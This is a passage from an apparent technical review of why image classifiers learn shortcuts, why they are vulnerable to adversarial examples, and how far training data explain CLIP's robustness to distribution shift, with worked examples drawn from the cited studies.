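If both strengths start at 0.001, the background path gets halfway to its first plateau at time 0.8. On that plateau, the network predicts +0.8 or −0.8 from the background alone. The average for the muzzle has fallen from 1 to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the muzzle path grows about a third as fast as before. It reaches half its final strength at around time 8, compared with 3.5 without the background. Until then, the network follows the background whenever the two features conflict, and it labels 90% of the training images correctly.

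Training for long enough would still give all the weight to the muzzle. The order of learning affects the finished network if training stops early or the gradients fade. That order depends here on the size of the features. If both had the value +1 or −1, the starting rates would be 0.8 and 1, and the network would learn the muzzle first. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (2022) summarises work on deep linear networks that found, more generally, that the variances of the inputs govern the speed of learning.

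### Spectral bias

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, found a different order. They trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, with 5 to 50 cycles over the interval. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the slowest wave was only a tenth as high as the fastest.

Frequency here refers to the function the network learns, not to the spatial frequency of an image. A function has a low frequency if its output changes slowly as its input changes. Fur is a fine pattern in an image, but the rule "more fur of this kind makes a cat more likely" could still have a low frequency.

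Rahaman and colleagues also trained a network on handwritten digits, adding wave-shaped noise to the values it had to predict. Slow waves hurt its performance on new digits, but fast waves did little harm to its best result, because the network fitted the true labels before it fitted the noise. Spectral bias is therefore a plausible reason why networks generalise, but it is harder to apply to shortcuts. Measuring frequencies directly takes too much computation when the input has many dimensions, and the arrangement of the data can make high frequencies easier to learn. For example, inspecting a set of farm photographs does not show whether the rule for grass has a lower frequency than the rule for cows.

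### Gradient starvation

Unlike these two accounts, gradient starvation explains why a network might never learn the second feature. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described how frequent features slow down the learning of rare ones.

The cause is cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers. It makes the gradient from each image proportional to one minus the probability that the network assigns to the right label. If that probability starts at 50% for cows in meadows and grass alone raises it to 99%, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.01. The images still contain cow shapes, but they now provide little gradient for learning them.

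*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turned this into a definition. Let s₁ be the strength of the first feature in the data and z₂ the network's response to the second feature at the end of training. The first feature starves the second if

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

which means that strengthening the first feature weakens the final response to the second. The paper proved that this happens for two overlapping features of unequal strength, in a network that stays close to its linear approximation. The definition needs no notion of simplicity, since one feature only has to be stronger than the other.

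In a demonstration, a network classifying points on a plane used both coordinates when neither was enough alone. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap between the classes, so that the horizontal coordinate alone could separate them, and the network then ignored the vertical one. A penalty on large outputs made the network use both coordinates again, but longer training, a different optimiser and standard regularisation did not. This supports the proposed mechanism, because the penalty stops the network from becoming so confident that the gradients vanish.

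### Simple features against complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they could measure each feature's simplicity exactly, by counting the straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the two classes using that feature alone. One piece is enough when all positive examples lie on the right and all negative ones on the left, but six are needed when the classes alternate in seven bands.

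They then made images by placing one picture above another. One class had a handwritten 0 above a car, and the other had a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four kinds of CNN, including a ResNet-50, learned to classify these images perfectly from the digits. Replacing the vehicles at random did not change their answers, although a CNN trained on the vehicles alone got 95.4% right.

In a further test, a simple feature predicted the label with 95% accuracy, and several complex seven-band features predicted it perfectly. Six fully connected networks all reached 94% to 95% accuracy on new data, and scrambling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance. Networks of the same sizes reached 100% when the simple feature was missing, so they were able to learn the seven-band features. In this case, simplicity bias lowered accuracy even on ordinary test data.

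These experiments are clean, but they do not isolate the effect of simplicity. White digits on black also have more contrast than small photographs of vehicles, so the digits may have been a stronger feature as well as a simpler one. A feature with three evenly filled bands has the same average value for both classes, so it has no strength in the sense used by Saxe and colleagues. Shah and colleagues also present the claim that shortcuts in real images are simple only as a hypothesis.

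### Predictivity and availability

Separating these influences requires varying how well a feature predicts the label independently of how easily a network can extract it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties predictivity and availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Each of their artificial examples contained a core feature and a shortcut feature. The core feature gave the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature was usually less accurate. They changed availability in two ways, by multiplying one feature by a larger number and by passing the other through random nonlinear layers that a network has to undo.

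Some reliance on the weaker feature is reasonable, because two imperfect clues can be better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculated how much the best possible classifier would rely on each feature and subtracted this from the trained network's reliance. The difference is the shortcut bias, which ranges from −1 to 1.

When both features predicted the label equally well, networks preferred the more available one. When its advantage in availability was large enough, they preferred this shortcut even though it was less predictive. In one example the bias was 0.53. The bias was stronger in deeper networks, and stronger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones.

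The same thing happened when a ResNet-18 was given images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. The network relied too much on the larger object, even when it was the less predictive one. This could be one reason networks use backgrounds, which often take up more of a photograph than the animal does.

Hermann and colleagues then used Waterbirds, a standard dataset of water birds and land birds pictured against water or land. The bird was always a 99% reliable guide to the label, while the reliability of the background varied. As the background became more reliable, accuracy for birds shown against the wrong background fell much more steeply than it would have for the best possible classifier. Making the background less available by removing patches or colour raised accuracy for these birds. Making the birds larger also helped, but this is weaker evidence about backgrounds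 because larger birds are easier to recognise anyway.

Their theory for this applies to very wide networks with two layers, for which the linear approximation around the starting weights holds. What such a network learns is a mixture of fixed basic functions called eigenfunctions. On this kind of data, a linear network has only one. Rescaling a feature multiplies the whole prediction by a constant, so the balance between the features stays the same. A ReLU network has two eigenfunctions, one of them curved, and rescaling a feature changes their mixture. The theorem says that a ReLU network is more sensitive to the first feature than to the second if

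a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

where a is the size of a feature and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero. The value of μ rises with predictivity, from 1.04 for a feature that is right 85% of the time to 1.28 for one that is right 90% of the time. The less reliable feature should therefore win once it is 1.28/1.04 = 1.24 times as large.

That number is only a rough guide. The proof replaces the ReLU function's kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that examples scatter very little around their class average. This scatter causes the features' errors, so the assumption is least accurate in the cases of interest.

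The assumption also affects the claim that linear networks have no bias towards available features. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, allowed for scatter and found that a fully trained linear network still favours the majority. In their simplest case, the images form separate clusters, and the network gives the direction of each cluster a weight of

w = πm / (σ² + πm²)

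where π is the cluster's share of the images, m is its distance from zero and σ² is the average scatter. With m = 1 and σ² = 0.5, a cluster with 90% of the images gets a weight of 0.64 and one with 10% gets 0.17. With almost no scatter (σ² = 0.001), both weights are about 0.99. Nonlinearity is therefore one source of the bias, and scatter in unbalanced data is another. Lim and colleagues also showed that the imbalance can survive the penalty on large outputs, so gradient starvation is not the whole explanation either.

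### Vision transformers and large pretrained models

Researchers have since found shortcuts in much larger models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 124 common but misleading patterns. Even the best models of the time often relied on them. Further training on synthetic examples helped the models handle patterns absent from that training, but their overall performance fell. This is some evidence that shortcuts also contribute to ordinary accuracy.

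Models with the same architecture can differ in how much they use shortcuts. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) compared three ViTs with the same architecture and measured how strongly each relied on patches outside the labelled object. On correctly classified images, the model trained with DINO, a self-supervised method, relied on these patches less than the other two. The paper's detection method also found watermarks that acted as strong cues.

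*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for shortcuts without human inspection. It maps which internal concepts of a ViT feed into which others, then searches for concepts that contribute a lot to a class but rarely occur with it in unbiased data. The method found such concepts for the hummingbird and freight car classes in a ViT trained on ImageNet.

It's easy to overcount shortcuts in such models because a fall in accuracy on unusual backgrounds can also come from confusion between similar classes, as *Concept Regions Matter* points out. A preference for simple features isn't always harmful. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied the strength of this preference in CLIP models and found that some tasks benefit from a stronger bias than others. It also notes that researchers had mostly applied measures of simplicity to small networks, and that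 differences between large models can be subtle.

### Does simplicity predict the shortcut?

An explanation by simplicity can easily go in a circle. Someone finds that a classifier uses grass, concludes that grass must be a simple feature, and then cites its simplicity as the reason. The variety of definitions makes this easier:

| Sense of "simple" | What training favours | Used by |
|---|---|---|
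| Strength | Patterns with a strong link to the output | Saxe and colleagues |
| Low frequency | Functions that change slowly as the input changes | Rahaman and colleagues |
| Few pieces | Features that a nearly straight boundary can separate | Shah and colleagues |
| Availability | Features that are large or easy to extract | Hermann and colleagues |

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes the notions of simplicity in the literature as not equivalent, and they can lead to opposite predictions about the metal token on the X-ray. The token is small, so a theory based on feature size would predict that a network ignores it. It also looks much the same on every scan, so a theory based on the shape of the decision boundary might predict that a network relies on it. Researchers who choose the definition after seeing the result can therefore explain either outcome.

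The word "feature" causes a similar problem. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that it has no general, rigorous definition, and that earlier experiments therefore used partly artificial images where the features were obvious.

A real prediction has to fix the definition and measure each feature before the features compete. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, come closest to this. They use a fifth sense of simplicity, the number of bits needed to describe a rule. For N training images, a rule costs

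total bits = L + N × D

where L is the length of the rule and D is the average number of extra bits per image needed to correct its predictions. The theory says that a network will learn the rule with the lowest total.

Suppose a rule based on colour has L = 100 and D = 0.4, and a rule based on shape has L = 1,000 and D = 0.1. For n images, the shape rule has the lower total, L + nD, once n exceeds 900/0.3 = 3,000. A third rule, which also uses a complicated set of watermarks, has L = 10,000 and D = 0, and its total is the lowest once n exceeds 9,000/0.1 = 90,000. With these invented numbers, the network should use shape alone between 3,000 and 90,000 images, so more data would first remove the colour shortcut and later introduce the watermark shortcut.

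Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks, varying how complex and how reliable each feature was. As the training set grew, the networks moved from one feature to the next in the order the theory predicted. This is a much stronger result than finding a shortcut and calling it simple, because the theory also predicts when the network will abandon the shortcut. However, the images were partly artificial, and the researchers knew all the candidate features in advance.

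Lim and colleagues brought the study of availability closer to real images by measuring how closely a feature matches the eigenfunctions that a network learns fastest. On datasets such as Waterbirds, the shortcut was more available and less predictive than the intended feature. But their theory implies that a network learns a feature faster when more training images share it, so their measure partly reflects how common the feature is. Hermann and colleagues had tried to keep availability separate from how common a feature is.

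The evidence so far suggests that simplicity bias can predict which feature a network will use from a short list, if the measure of simplicity is chosen beforehand, at least in small controlled experiments. For models such as CLIP, researchers still mostly use the term to label shortcuts they have already found. The three ViTs that relied on surroundings to different degrees suggest that a measure made on one network may not carry over even to another with the same architecture but a different training method.

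A fairer test on photographs would begin with a list of candidate features, such as grass, coat and outline. Researchers would train a separate network on each feature alone and record how many images it needed. They would publish a predicted ranking before training a network on all the features together. Even if the ranking were correct, the method would miss any unlisted feature, and few people would have thought to list a metal token on an X-ray.

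## Adversarial examples: errors in the network or features in the data

Adversarial examples are images altered to make a network change its answer, but so slightly that people still see the same object. They are the main evidence that networks use features too faint for people to see. Researchers disagree about whether these images exploit mistakes in the network or real regularities in photographs.

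### Small changes with large effects

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use the standard definition. An altered image x + δ is an adversarial example for a classifier f if

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

and a person would still give it the original label. Here δ is the change and ε is the limit on its size. Researchers measure the size either by the largest change to any single pixel value or by the length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For CIFAR-10, a common limit on the largest change is 8 of the 255 steps of brightness. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can try every change, so published figures are upper limits.

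Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation rarely changes a network's prediction, because it is unrelated to the network's weights. Natural corruption, such as fog or camera blur, can alter an image far more, but it also arises independently of the network. Adversarial examples show the worst case for a particular network, which can do badly on them even if it does well in typical fog.

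An early explanation, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, is that networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so many small changes add up. Suppose a unit multiplies 10,000 inputs by weights of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. Changing every input by 0.01, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the output by

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10

although no single input changes visibly. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel, and the output typically moves by only √10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1. The chosen change is 100 times as effective. With 100 inputs it would be only 10 times as effective, so the advantage grows with the size of the image. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that adversarial examples do become easier to construct as the number of inputs rises, but could not determine whether the data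 or the architecture is responsible.

The linear account explains how a small change can have a large effect. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out that this account is incomplete. Some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation fails, and less linear networks are not more robust. The account also does not explain why an image designed to fool one network often fools another with different weights, which researchers call transfer.

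The usual defence is adversarial training. At each step, an algorithm searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the objective, and the network then learns from the changed images with their original labels. In tests by Ilyas and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0% when the images were adversarially changed by up to a length of 0.5. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 90.8% and 70.9% correctly. Both networks had the same number of inputs, so the large number of inputs cannot fully explain why the ordinary network was vulnerable.

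### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples come from useful patterns in the data:

1. Training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.
2. Some features predict the label on new photographs, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them.
3. Classifiers with ordinary training learn to use some of these features.
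4. Reversing them changes the classifier's answer, which produces an adversarial example.
5. Classifiers trained on similar photographs learn similar features, so an image that fools one often fools another.

The third step needs evidence of its own, because a network may ignore a predictive feature that is hard to extract.

To make the argument precise, they consider two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if

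average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if this still holds after the most damaging permitted change to each image:

average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose the first average is 0.4. If the permitted changes can lower y · f(x) by 0.1 on every image, the second average is 0.3 and the feature is robust. If they can lower it by 0.6, the second average is −0.2. The feature is then useful but non-robust, because the changes make it point to the wrong class on average.

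### The relabelling experiment

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way. They then gave each training image a new label and changed the image slightly so that the network would give it that label. On CIFAR-10, the typical change to a pixel value was at most about 1% of the brightness range. To a person, the resulting training set looked mislabelled, with, for example, an obvious dog labelled "frog".

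They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In one version of the experiment, the new labels were random. In the other, every image of a class got the same new label, so all dogs were labeled as frogs, for example.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine groups of ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
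| Changed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, fixed new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed version is the harder test because everything a person can see in the training images suggests the wrong label. A network that learned only the visible features would label a dog in the test set as a frog and get almost nothing right. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the actual network chose the correct label for 43.7% and the label suggested by the visible features for only 16.2%, where guessing would give 10% for either.

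As a control, the researchers repeated the fixed version with images designed to fool an adversarially trained network, which should make little use of non-robust features. This time the new network gave 5.8% of the test images the correct label and 65.5% the label suggested by the visible features. Slightly altered images with wrong labels therefore produce the effect only if the alterations come from a network that uses non-robust features.

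A second experiment tried to remove these features from the data. For each training image, the researchers started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until its representation in an adversarially trained network nearly matched that of the training image. A new network trained normally on the adjusted images had a robust accuracy of 48.2% for changes up to a length of 0.25, compared with 4.5% for one trained normally on the original photographs. Changing only the training images can therefore make a network more robust. However, the researchers used an adversarially trained network to make the new images, so the images may carry over some of the effects of its training.

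### A model with two Gaussian clouds

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple model mathematically. Each class is a cloud of points with a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The clouds have centres μ and −μ and the same variances. If the features vary independently, the best classifier gives feature i the weight

wᵢ = μᵢ/σᵢ²

where σᵢ² is its variance. Suppose a shape feature has a centre of 1 and a variance of 1, while a faint texture feature has a centre of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Both centres are one standard deviation from zero, so the two features are equally useful. But the weights are 1 and 10. An average image of the positive class scores 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. Lowering the shape feature by 0.3 leaves a score of 1.7, whereas lowering the texture feature by 0.3 gives −1 and changes the answer.

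A change of 0.3 counts the same toward the limit on adversarial changes whether it is in shape or texture, but it is 0.3 standard deviations of the data for shape and 3 for texture. The paper proves that, for a given total variance, an adversary can worsen the model's fit to the data the least when the variance is equal in every direction.

Adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if the variances were larger:

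σ²_robust = σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

The term 1/λ grows with the size of the changes used in training. If this term is 0.1, the two variances become 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. Lowering the texture feature by 0.3 now reduces the average score only from 0.91 to 0.69, so the answer stays the same. The drawback is that the classifier makes less use of a predictive feature, which is consistent with the lower ordinary accuracy of adversarially trained networks.

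The model shows that the proposed mechanism is possible, but it is weak evidence about photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a Gaussian problem in which a classifier trained against an arbitrarily strong adversary can still reach perfect accuracy on unperturbed inputs. This does not happen on CIFAR-10.

### Perturbations without useful features

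One objection to the version with random labels is that changing an image of a dog so that a network labels it "frog" might make it very slightly more frog-like in ways that people could see if the change were larger. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier using only provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random version and 6.8% after training on the fixed one. The random version therefore overstates the contribution of non-robust features, but the objection does not undermine the result from the fixed version.

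Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features at all. He looked for changes that fooled one ResNet-18 but not ten others trained from different starting weights, and then repeated the fixed-label experiment. With a limit of 8 brightness steps per pixel value, the results on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

| | Standard changes | Nakkiran's changes |
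|---|---|---|
| Success against the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after relabelled training, correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy after relabelled training, shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new network learned nothing useful from Nakkiran's changes and followed the visible features instead. Even with the standard changes, it followed the visible features more often than the hidden ones, the reverse of the original result. In this experiment, networks prefer non-robust features more or less strongly depending on how the researcher alters the images.

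Nakkiran also built a dataset of black squares and white squares, with a little pixel noise and 10% wrong labels. Pixel values ran from about −1 to 1, and a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9. He trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 was then enough to alter its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so the vulnerability here came from memorising wrong labels.

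Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the data are the only cause. They also thought Nakkiran's results supported their account of transfer, because his changes neither fooled other networks nor taught them anything useful. This is a reasonable reading, although he had deliberately selected changes that did not transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls examples that do not come from useful features "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

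Non-robust features may be meaningful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

### Other training objectives

If non-robust features are real properties of images, they might also help networks that learn without labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with three self-supervised objectives: matching different views of an image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They trained networks on images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then measured the accuracy of a linear probe on the embeddings. They divided each accuracy by that of a network trained on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these objectives and ordinary classification was 0.791 for robust features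 and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

Adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained as classifiers, but poorly between models trained with different objectives, even when the models shared an architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one objective. This narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but doesn't refute it, because a pattern that predicts labels on new photographs can still be of little use for filling in missing patches.

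The finding that a network can gain the benefits of adversarial training through the images it is trained on held up less well. Li and colleagues used stronger attacks, and a different limit on the changes to each image, to test networks trained on "robust" images. Robust accuracy was low for classifiers and 0.23% for the worst self-supervised objective. They conclude that changing the data is not enough and that the training method must also address vulnerability.

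### Superposition

Newer work looks for the cause in superposition. When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, the directions that stand for them overlap. If aᵢ is the activity of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with a length of 1, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i other than j

Suppose 100 other features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. Activating each of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "cat". Ordinary images activate few features at once, so they cause little interference. The arithmetic is similar to that of the linear account, but this explanation also predicts which changes to an image will fool the network.

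Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and it also increased vulnerability, apart from one dip. Adversarial training reduced both. They could not control superposition directly in ResNet-18, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations using a few features at a time, and found that these worked better on adversarially trained networks. This result is consistent with less superposition, but the account by Ilyas and colleagues also predicts it, since a network that does not use non-robust features has fewer features to store.

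Stevinson and colleagues made more exact predictions by using the overlaps between features in a small linear network to calculate the most damaging change to its input. The changes found by a standard search pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated one, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When correlations in the training data forced different networks into the same arrangement of features, 98% of adversarial examples transferred between them, compared with 5% for uncorrelated data. With enough dimensions to keep all the classes separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

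They then narrowed the layer before the output of a ViT trained on CIFAR-10. With 2 dimensions for 10 classes, the overlaps between classes in this layer predicted how an adversarial change would affect the scores of the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, so overlap explains much less when the layer has enough dimensions for all the classes. However, a strong penalty on large weights restored the effect without narrowing the layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

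Gorton and Lewis think superposition can also explain the relabelling experiment, because adversarial changes contain mixtures of useful features. But if those mixtures never occurred in ordinary images, learning them would not help a network classify ordinary test images. So some part of each change must resemble what ordinary images of the new class contain, as Ilyas and colleagues argue.

### The space of images and the limits of scale

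A geometric account considers the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, including ones that look like noise to people. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimated the number of dimensions of this set. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. For an ordinary network, the set for one class had about 3,060 dimensions, whereas the set of natural images of a class has only about 20. If a set extends in almost every direction, any image is likely to be close to it.

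In a simplified model that replaces the real set with an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random image to the set fell from about 500 when the set had few dimensions to about 50 when it had all 3,072. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions, as the account predicts. CLIP had the same problem as ordinary classifiers, with sets that filled more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions even for a meaningless string of letters.

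The correlation may come partly from the method. Salvatore and colleagues sampled each set by starting from random noise and changing it until the network was confident. If a network is easy to fool, the samples stay close to the noise and keep the noise's many dimensions. The network's vulnerability could then cause the high estimate, rather than result from high dimension. Training networks to have smaller sets, without adversarial training, would be a better test.

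More computation makes networks more robust, but slowly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached a robust accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10 with 300 million synthetic training images. They predicted from smaller runs that robust accuracy would plateau near 90%. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. The exact figure is very uncertain because it extrapolates far beyond their largest run, which used just over 10²¹ calculations.

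People also scored only about 90% in a small test on the altered images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fitted their original labels. Those images are not adversarial examples by the definition above, and a network shouldn't have to give them the old label. Even so, Salvatore and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that networks were still far less robust than human vision.

### What relabelling shows about the data

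The fixed-label experiment and its control are good evidence that ordinary photographs contain patterns that are invisible to people but help classify new photographs. Networks can learn these patterns even when the visible features contradict them. Better regularisation or more data might therefore remove errors caused by memorising wrong labels but still leave many adversarial examples.

The experiment does not measure what share of adversarial examples comes from such patterns, and it does not rule out effects of architecture and training. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the same relabelled images, some learned much more than others, and the original network's adversarial examples fooled those architectures most often. The self-supervised networks show that the training objective matters too.

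Researchers could separate these influences by repeating the fixed-label experiment with source networks that differ only in the width of one layer. If the narrower network were easier to fool, but a new network trained on its altered images classified ordinary photographs less accurately than one trained on the wider network's images, the extra vulnerability would come from how the narrower network stores features. If both new networks were equally accurate, the narrower network would probably be relying on the same patterns in the data as the wider one.

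## Robustness to new kinds of image, and how far the training data explain it

Unlike adversarial examples, most unfamiliar images are not designed to fool a network, but a network trained on ImageNet may still fail to recognise a drawing of a dog or a chair photographed from below. When CLIP appeared in 2021, it classified such images far better than earlier models. Researchers soon traced most of this advantage to its training images, but they needed several more rounds of experiments to narrow down which properties of the images matter.

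### Effective robustness

Researchers test this kind of robustness with image sets that share ImageNet's categories:

- ImageNetV2 contains new photographs, which its makers collected by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.
- ObjectNet shows objects against random backgrounds, rotated or from unusual viewpoints.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of the classes.
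- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

Models that are more accurate on ImageNet are usually more accurate on these sets too, so ordinary accuracy is a confound in any comparison of robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, remove it with a measure from earlier work. They fit a curve β to the results of many ImageNet-trained models, which predicts accuracy on the shifted images from ordinary accuracy. Then

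effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − β(ordinary accuracy)

OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that introduced the model, compares a CLIP model with ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. Both score 76.2% on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, ResNet-101 scores 64.3% and CLIP 70.1%, and on ImageNet-R they score 37.7% and 88.9%. If ResNet-101 lies exactly on the curve, its effective robustness is zero and CLIP's is the gap between their scores, which is 5.8 percentage points on ImageNetV2 and 51.2 on ImageNet-R. A hypothetical model that scored 80% on ImageNet and 68% on ImageNetV2 would beat ResNet-101 on both sets, but its effective robustness would also be zero if the curve predicted 68% for a model of that accuracy. Before CLIP, years of work on training methods had produced no comparable gain on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

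The curve becomes almost a straight line if one first converts each accuracy with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, explain the line with a simple model. An image is a list of d numbers, equal to yθ plus random noise, where the label y is +1 or −1 and θ is the direction that separates the two classes. A linear classifier estimates θ from n training images. Its score for a test image adds up many independent pieces of noise, so the scores follow a normal distribution, and for test set j

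Φ⁻¹(accuracyⱼ) = cos(θⱼ, θ) · ρⱼ · ρ · α/ξ

Here θⱼ is the separating direction in the test set, and ρⱼ and ρ are the strengths of signal relative to noise in the test and training images. The number α is √(n/d), and ξ measures how much randomness the training algorithm adds. Dividing the equation for shifted images (j = 2) by the one for ordinary images (j = 1) gives the slope of the line:

slope = cos(θ₂, θ)ρ₂ / (cos(θ₁, θ)ρ₁)

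The number of training images and the algorithm cancel out, so in this model more data or a better algorithm moves a classifier along its line, and only training images with a different θ can move it to another line. This agrees with earlier tests of several hundred real models, in which changing the architecture, training algorithm or dataset size seldom changed effective robustness.

*Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) found that the line does not hold for artificial corruptions such as pixelation and random noise. The line also depends on which ordinary images are used. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that when other researchers accounted for ordinary accuracy on both ImageNet and YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned Flickr images, none of the models they tested, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others. Effective robustness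 therefore compares accuracy on two particular test sets, and a high value does not mean that a model copes with unfamiliar images in general.

### The same images with different training

CLIP differed from ImageNet classifiers in the number and variety of its training images, its training on captions, its contrastive objective (learning to match images with their captions) and its use of text prompts to classify images. Fang and colleagues tried to separate these possible causes of CLIP's robustness.

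To test whether learning from language makes a model more robust, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one ResNet-50 on the images and these captions, using CLIP's method, and another as an ordinary classifier on the same images and their labels. The two models had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. They then repeated the CLIP-style training, starting from the text network of OpenAI's model, which had already learned from 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

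Fang and colleagues ran the converse test, keeping varied images and removing most of the language. They trained a ViT on the images of YFCC-15M with SimCLR, which uses no captions. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names and trained a classifier on the 1.7 million images with exactly one match. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Training on YFCC images with little more than simple labels therefore produced nearly the same robustness.

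The contrastive objective does not explain the robustness by itself either, since three contrastive methods applied to ImageNet images gave little or no effective robustness. It might still help when combined with varied images, because both YFCC models were trained contrastively. Over a hundred prompt variations also gave no real gain. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. For dataset size, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments in which training on random subsets of a dataset left models on the same line.

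One study concluded that the distribution of training images almost exclusively determines CLIP's robustness. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) describes another study from the same year, in which models trained with captions outperformed SimCLR models, given enough data and descriptive, consistent captions. That study measured how well models adapt to new tasks rather than their robustness, so both results can be right.

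A later experiment is harder to reconcile with the claim that training images explain CLIP's robustness "almost exclusively", though they could still be the largest cause. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on mixtures of photographs, sketches, paintings and other styles. Adding styles made both more robust, but CLIP consistently did better than the classifiers. The paper suggests that richer captions are responsible, but it did not isolate their effect, and the captions for most of the non-photographic images were simple templates such as "an image of a dog".

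### Mixing sources dilutes robustness

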